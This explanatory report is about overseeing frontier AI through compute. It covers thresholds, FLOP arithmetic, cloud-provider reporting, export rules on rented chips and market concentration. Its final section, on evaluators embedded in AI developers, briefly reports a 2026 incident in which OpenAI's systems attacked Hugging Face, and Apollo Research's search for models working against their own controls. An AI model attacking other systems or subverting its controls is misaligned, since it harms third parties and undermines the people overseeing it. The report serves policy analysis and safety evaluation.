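Proponents base the case for oversight through computing power on four properties. Large training runs are detectable, computation is quantifiable, and the chips come through a narrow supply chain. Computing power is also excludable, meaning a supplier can refuse to sell or rent it.

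A government could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and stop those who break the rules. The paper's examples include an international register of AI chips, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and training runs that cannot start until several parties approve. Its authors disagreed about which of these would be desirable. Governments have so far adopted milder measures, mainly reporting requirements for developers and controls on chip exports.

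Most later critics accept that compute can be counted but doubt how well the count indicates risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed limits would probably fail. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a common position by then was that a compute threshold works as a first screen but not as a whole system of oversight.

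### Training-compute thresholds

The main attraction of a training-compute threshold is that a developer can work out the FLOP of a planned run before starting it, whereas testing requires a model that already exists.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force since August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
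| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training plans and safety test results to the federal government | Lapsed; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

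The EU's threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model does not pose that risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model that used less computation. The American state laws allow neither exception, but their higher threshold exempts more developers.

All these laws rely on developers to count the computing power they use. To check the count, a regulator needs to know how large the cluster was and how long it ran.

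### Estimating the size of a run

The calculation is a single multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer trains a model on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and utilisation is 25%, the figure used earlier to price a training run:

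25,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.25 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and just under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The run would pass the EU's threshold on its nineteenth day and need 187 days to reach California's.

The supplier knows the exact number of chips and days, but it has to estimate the utilisation. If the true figure were 52%, the same run would also pass California's threshold. Even running nonstop at peak speed, 25,000 H100s need almost 47 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a customer that books them for a month cannot have crossed that threshold, whatever the utilisation.

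The estimate also assumes that the cluster was used for one model the whole time. But developers run many experiments, and only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to the final training runs of released models. A customer's total computing use can therefore be many times larger than its largest run. An outside estimate is useful for deciding which customers to question, but it is weak evidence that any of them broke the law.

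The thresholds are also now low relative to the largest clusters. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. At 25% utilisation it would reach the EU's threshold in under two days and California's in about 16.

### What a cloud provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as governments rely on banks to check customers for money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. Providers would protect their data centres against theft, record how much computing power each customer used, verify what large customers had told the regulator, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

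If the developer in the example rented its 25,000 chips, the provider's billing system would already show who was paying, for which chips and for how many hours. The provider's engineers could also see how busy the machines were and how much data moved between them. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use such data to recognise a large training run and add up its computation without looking at the customer's code.

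Network traffic helps distinguish training from everyday use. During training, chips combine their results at every step, so traffic inside the cluster is heavy and regular, and little of it leaves the building. A cluster that answers users' questions exchanges data with the internet all day, and its load rises and falls with demand. The difference is becoming less clear, though, because in reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, the model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so part of the training run looks like everyday use. Heim and colleagues also list deliberate disguise as an unsolved problem.

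A cloud provider cannot tell whether a training run uses novels or virology papers, or whether the developer carried out a promised safety test, unless it can read the customer's code and data. Confidential computing may eventually help. It runs a program in a sealed part of the chip, which can produce a signed statement of what it ran. A customer could then prove a particular fact about its training run while keeping everything else secret. Heim and colleagues say providers may be able to offer this after more research.

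Loss of privacy is the main drawback for customers, and its extent depends on the kind of check. Providers already have names, chip counts and dates on their invoices, but passing these to a government is still risky because rivals could learn from a leak when a developer was about to finish a new model. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial secrets as a danger of compute oversight, along with threats to personal privacy and the concentration of power. Checks that require code or training data would be far more intrusive. A hospital or a defence company might reasonably refuse them, and foreign governments might stop buying from American providers.

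Both papers would limit the damage by exempting small users. Heim and colleagues focus on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so Jigsaw's leisure firm would never appear in the records.

The US government began to write part of this into law. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this know-your-customer duty to domestic customers who used frontier amounts of compute. The proposal was still a draft when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on foreign training runs. He left in place a 2021 order that was also a legal basis for the identity checks. In the EU, the AI Act's compute threshold creates duties for developers but not for the cloud providers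 that serve them.

### Export controls and rented chips

Customer checks returned in 2026 through export law, the strictest form of compute-based oversight now in force. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, confirmed that the requirement also applies to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

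Export controls did not cover renting remote access to chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. A Chinese developer that could not buy chips could therefore rent the same chips in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia.

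The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, it needs a licence itself. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

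"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800:

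12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 25% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about 20 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The export rule therefore applies to clusters far smaller than those frontier developers use, which makes sense if it is meant to deny compute to particular companies as well as monitor the largest training runs.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule is binding now, but the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January and may revise it.

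The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set tiered licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some models' weights. The government had never enforced it.

American policy has become stricter in some ways but not in others. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), officials consider some chip sales to China case by case, and the seller must have know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy certain chips but find others harder to rent.

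*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a news agency report, describes the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in June. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, said China should not dodge export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A provider that reports a customer may lose that customer's business, so a voluntary scheme would probably catch less misuse than a compulsory one.

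### Checking where chips are

Export controls depend on chips staying where the exporter sent them, but smugglers have already taken some to China. The Chip Security Act, still a bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options: inspections of the buyer's site, declarations by companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

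The signal method would show how far away a chip could be by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip would sign the reply with a secret key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer doesn't establish where the chip is, because ordinary networks add delays. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and lets another machine answer.

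Industry has given mixed accounts of whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

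Rehman (2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill allows "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, whereas surprise visits would catch missing chips. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman claims no legal training, but the text she quotes supports both points. The inspections matter only if the department chooses them over the other options. Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence spending law, whose final text is due in December.

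Location checks would make it harder to hide chips, but they don't show who is using the chips or for what. If a Chinese developer rented chips in Malaysia, the chips would pass every check because they would be where they were supposed to be.

### Limits that do not depend on the market

Any fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in about two years. At the fast end, the same drop would take less than seven months. The number of chips in the earlier example would fall from 25,000 to about 8,300 after a year at the slow rate, or to about 420 at the fast rate, which is fewer than the 760 that trigger the November export rule.

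Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, but it would then cover universities and small companies whose models pose little danger. *The Closing Window* warns that oversight through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. That is an extreme case, but estimates vary so widely that it is hard to know how long the approach will last, which is a reason to review thresholds often.

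A developer can also improve a model after the main stage of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the first stage. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and may come close to its abilities at a fraction of the cost. California's law counts a developer's later fine-tuning toward the model's total computation. The EU's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation, which is far more than most fine-tuning uses.

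The count of training computation leaves out the computation spent while a model is in use. A model can reason for longer, or try a problem a hundred times and submit its best answer, and *Beyond Training* notes that this sometimes takes as much computation as a small training run. The paper therefore proposes separate checks on the use of models. These would raise more serious privacy questions than checks on training, because they would involve the people and companies who use AI every day, not just the few developers that train the largest models.

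Some dangerous systems do not need much compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of specialised military models, for which they recommend other kinds of oversight.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which makes it harder for any one supplier to see its full size. However, the November rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one.

Google, Meta and SpaceX train mainly on their own machines, so no outside cloud provider can check their figures. Heim and colleagues would give a company that supplies its own computing power the same duties as any other compute provider, so that a developer could not avoid those duties by calling its usage internal. But the company would then be checking itself. A regulator can use satellite images, building permits and the power supply to estimate a site's capacity, and from that the most a developer could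 have trained there. To find out what the developer did train, the regulator would need the right to inspect the company's records.

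## Would a less concentrated market make oversight easier or harder?

With more suppliers of computing power, a government would find it harder to locate every large training run, but it might trust each supplier's reports more. Today's big suppliers often own stakes in the developers they would have to report on, or build competing models themselves. New suppliers have fewer such ties, but also less money to check customers.

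### How many suppliers a regulator would need

Suppose a regulator wants reports from suppliers that together hold 90% of the market. If three suppliers hold a third each, it needs reports from all three, which covers the whole market. If the three largest instead hold 28%, 21% and 14%, or 63% together, and firms with 3% each share the rest, the regulator also needs reports from nine of the small firms, so 12 suppliers in all. If the small firms hold 1% each, it needs reports from 27 of them, so 30 suppliers in all.

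| Market | Suppliers needed for 90% | Concentration index (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal suppliers | 3 | 3,333 |
| 28%, 21%, 14%, the rest in firms of 3% | 12 | 1,530 |
| 28%, 21%, 14%, the rest in firms of 1% | 30 | 1,458 |

The three large shares are those of AWS, Microsoft and Google in cloud revenue at the end of 2025, and are only illustrative. Between the last two rows, the number of suppliers more than doubles but the index falls by only 72 points. Because the index squares each firm's share, small firms barely affect it, but they would make up most of a supervisor's workload.

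Even oversight of 90% of the world's AI compute may be too little. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so the other 10% would be about 2 million. At 25% utilisation, about 52,000 H100s reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The chips outside oversight could support about 38 such runs at once if they sat in large enough clusters. At the same utilisation, a firm with 1% of the world's chips could complete one run in just over three weeks.

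It makes more sense to choose which suppliers to oversee by cluster size than by market share. The lapsed Executive Order 14110 took this approach, requiring owners to report the existence and location of any cluster with fast internal links and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, as Heim and colleagues describe. That is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below the limit could still pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks, so a market with many mid-sized suppliers would need a much lower limit.

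The frontier market is still far from the 30-supplier case. OpenAI and Anthropic together rent chips or buildings from fewer than ten large companies.

### Small suppliers and lenient countries

Proposals for this kind of oversight relied on there being few suppliers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government work closely with industry on a threshold that moves with the technology and on clear rules for keeping records and reporting high-risk customers. That is easier with five companies than with fifty. Heim and colleagues likewise count on the limited number of providers that can supply enough compute for a high-risk model.

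Checking customers has a fixed cost, which takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose that identity checks, ownership searches and usage records cost at least $5 million a year. That minimum would be about 0.003% of revenue for AWS, which takes in roughly $44 billion a quarter, but 5% for a specialist AI cloud with revenue of $100 million a year. Many newcomers may also struggle to make a profit, which would give them little reason to question a customer who pays on time.

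Competition also makes oversight harder. If one supplier asks for ownership documents and its rival does not, a customer with something to hide will choose the rival, and a customer who just dislikes paperwork may do the same.

Heim and colleagues warn that if one country imposes oversight alone, customers and suppliers may move to places with less scrutiny. Some governments may encourage this to attract investment, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes. They also note that countries such as India, Japan and the UK want their own computing capacity, which could make them less interested in common rules.

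Under its November 2026 rule on rented chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chip exports. The rule also favours large American suppliers. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that they need only file monthly reports in Malaysia or Brazil, where a local competitor needs a licence. Oversight can itself push a market towards concentration, because governments find it easiest to supervise companies from their own country.

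If a less concentrated market makes cloud providers harder to oversee, a regulator can check one step further up the supply chain, where there are far fewer firms. Nvidia now demands lists of customers and their capacity needs from specialist AI clouds before it allocates chips to them, according to a report by The Information relayed in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Sellers of Nvidia chips have also told these clouds that they will get no chips if any capacity goes to Chinese firms (Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, citing CNBC). That is stricter than the rule, which allows small amounts without a licence and larger amounts with one.

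If these reports are right, Nvidia is collecting much of what a regulator would want to know about dozens of small suppliers. But it has not published its requirements, and it collects this information to decide who gets scarce chips. It also owns shares in Anthropic, one of the largest users of those chips. The information would not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

### Suppliers that gain from staying silent

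A concentrated market has fewer suppliers to supervise, but they are not neutral. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that anyone who assesses an AI developer should not own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Amazon and Google would not qualify to assess Anthropic because they are large shareholders in it.

If a report to the government delayed a model and took 5% off Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose about $8 billion on its $161 billion stake. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the supplier and developer are partners or the same firm. They suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, limits on the closest partnerships and possibly licences for suppliers.

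A supplier that competes with its customer would be tempted to use oversight records to its own advantage. Google and SpaceX, for example, train their own models and rent chips to Anthropic. If the law required them to keep detailed records of Anthropic's training, they could learn when Anthropic was about to finish a model.

More suppliers would weaken these conflicts, but a new supplier may depend on its customer in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about nine-tenths of the value of frontier compute contracts. A small company that has borrowed to build a data centre for one of them would find it hard to report its only large customer, and it would also fail Anthropic's test. Conflicts of interest would persist until there were more buyers as well as more suppliers.

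Large suppliers can also be too important to punish. In 2012 the bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle American charges over money laundering and sanctions, and avoided prosecution. A 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that senior officials, fearing for the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to bring charges. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) raises a similar worry that states that depend on a few cloud and chip companies for AI may be less able to enforce their own rules.

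The UK's agreements with AWS and Microsoft can support either answer. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted promises instead of imposing binding rules, which makes it look weak. But it covered most of the British market within months by reaching agreements with only two companies, which would have been much harder with thirty.

One failure also does more damage in a concentrated market. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of failing to report properly, independently of the others:

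| | Three equal suppliers | Thirty equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one fails | 27% | 96% |
| Chance that a third or more of the market goes unreported | 27% | less than 0.1% |

Thirty suppliers would give a government a more reliable overall picture than three, but three would make it easier to stop one determined developer from finding a gap. Suppliers' failures would not be independent, because suppliers might use the same faulty software or misread the same rule. Small firms would also probably fail more often than large ones.

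### When customers can leave easily

Switching suppliers can become easier without the number of suppliers changing. Customers could move freely in a concentrated market of three suppliers with interchangeable services, but hardly any would move in a fragmented market of thirty suppliers with incompatible chips and ten-year contracts.

Lock-in helps a government that wants to stop a developer. A developer whose software works only on one supplier's chips may need months to start again elsewhere if that supplier cuts it off. If it can move in a week, the government has to order every supplier to cut it off at once. Lock-in also lets a supplier ask a developer awkward questions without losing its business.

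Easy switching helps a government discipline a supplier. Closing a bank or a cloud provider is a credible threat only if its customers can move elsewhere. If cloud customers could move as easily as British bank customers, who can switch accounts in seven working days, a regulator could suspend a dishonest provider without stranding everyone who relied on it. A developer that could leave would also have less to fear from a supplier that competes with it.

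The European and British switching rules would have little effect on oversight of the largest developers, because long contracts would still tie them to their suppliers. The rules matter more for companies just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size costs about $22 million on standard rented chips, and a company that buys standard cloud services can change supplier between models. Each supplier would then see only part of the company's compute use.

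### Adding up a customer's suppliers

A customer can also use several suppliers at once. Suppose a developer rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days from each of four suppliers. At 25% utilisation, each supplier provides at most 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. No supplier has done anything wrong or has anything to report, even though the total is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold.

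Heim and colleagues call deliberate splitting "structuring", a term from money laundering, and found it less worrying than it sounds. New models need about ten times the computation of the previous generation, so a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold set just above today's models would need more than ten suppliers. That argument is weaker in a market with thirty suppliers, and it fails for runs only a few times above the threshold, as in the example. Splitting would still be technically difficult, because chips in different companies' buildings exchange results slowly. It is easier for experiments, or for the stage of training in which a model produces practice answers.

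The American export rule has the same gap. It applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. Only linked sites count together, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all, without any site crossing the limit, provided those data centres had no other Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

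The remedy is pooled reporting, in which every supplier reports each large customer's compute use to one place that adds it up. Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers exchange this information in a form that protects privacy, but they warn that sharing customers' details among competitors could raise antitrust problems. Having a regulator collect the reports would avoid this. The total would still not prove that a developer had broken a rule, because 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have trained one model or a dozen, but the regulator could use it to decide which developers to question.

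### Could portability tools carry the reports?

Pooled reporting needs a common name for each customer, a common way to record usage, and a place to keep the records. Portability rules are already leading to tools similar to all three, but each would need to be adapted.

The CMA wants logins that work across clouds. These logins identify the people and programs that may use an account, but a regulator needs to know which company is behind the account and who owns that company. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code used in finance, is a better model. Governments backed it after the 2008 crisis, when regulators could not tell how much different banks had at stake with Lehman Brothers. Regulators use it to add up a company's trades across all its trading partners. Cloud suppliers could ask large customers for the same code.

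Standard interfaces look more promising. The ones the Data Act requires let customers reach their own data and services but do not report usage to anyone. However, AWS, Microsoft and Google already support FOCUS, a common format for cloud bills that lets customers with several clouds compare their spending. A report of chip type, number of chips and hours would be a small extract from such a bill.

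Central registers are the weakest match for oversight. The database behind phone number portability records which carrier serves each number, but not how long calls last. The Data Act's online registers list export formats and hold no customer records.

The Data Act could even make oversight harder. A supplier must delete a departing customer's data once the retrieval period ends, whereas banks must usually keep identity records for at least five years after a customer leaves. Tax law would probably require suppliers to keep invoices but might not cover detailed usage records, so a reporting law would have to specify which of those they must keep. That would be easy compared with creating a general legal duty for cloud suppliers to report, which neither the EU nor the US has.

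### What banks' checks cost and achieve

Banks have the longest experience reporting on their own customers. They check identities, keep records and tell the authorities about suspicious payments. American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to stay under that limit is a crime. All the reports go to one agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which can combine a customer's activity across banks.

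The system is expensive and catches little. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so has an interest in large numbers, put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that the authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2% of it:

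$1.6 trillion × 0.002 = $3.2 billion

Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that member states confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. The researcher Ronald Pol concluded in 2020 that anti-money-laundering compliance costs more than a hundred times the criminal money it recovers. These estimates come from different years, rest on guesses about hidden money, and leave out crimes that the checks deterred.

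Experience in banking only partly supports the fear that small firms are harder to oversee. Danske Bank's branch in Estonia, a minor office in a small country, handled about €200 billion for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious. That fits the idea that money launderers seek out the weakest point. But TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty in 2024 after leaving $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years, despite having a big compliance department.

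Overseeing compute suppliers would be easier than overseeing banks in one way, because there would be far fewer reports. American financial firms filed 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up. If thirty compute suppliers each had twenty customers large enough to be reported, the regulator would receive 600 files. A large training run is also harder to disguise than a payment, since it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The number of suppliers is therefore a smaller problem than it is in banking, and the regulator's ability to read and combine the reports matters more.

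Banking also offers a model for dealing with lenient countries. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards for money-laundering checks, and countries that ignore them find it harder to use the international banking system. Heim and colleagues propose a similar system for compute, in which countries that adopt common oversight get access to advanced chips. This depends on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in chips, and on governments agreeing about the danger of AI, which they do less readily than they agree about the danger of organised crime.

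### Evaluators inside the developers

Oversight could instead start with developers, and the number of suppliers each one used would then matter much less. In autumn 2026, two leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its offices and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can demand some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to block publication of an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, though it made no redactions (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

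OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models work against their own controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, have their own assignments.

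Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally, and they depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A cloud supplier would have been even less likely to catch it, because it sees chips and network traffic but not what the models are doing.

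METR has already shown that an insider can disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a question that counting FLOP could not have settled.

The access has limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from helping competitors. METR was free to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions. OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to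 employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme because OpenAI adopted it voluntarily, but finds that it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Because these arrangements are voluntary, companies can end them.

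These arrangements also cover only two developers, and there are many more developers than large compute suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, puts the concentration index for organisations that produce frontier models at around 490 in 2025, the same as in a market of about twenty equal-sized developers. Its definition of "frontier" is broad, and Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models it counts. American evaluators are unlikely to get access to those organisations' offices.

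If a developer cooperates, evaluators could work out its total compute use across suppliers. Anthropic's software spreads its jobs across its suppliers' chips, so the company knows its total better than any supplier could. An evaluator with access to those records could check the total against invoices from a few suppliers. Regulators most need supplier reports for developers that have no evaluators or that nobody has heard of, and collecting those reports would be much harder with thirty suppliers than with three.
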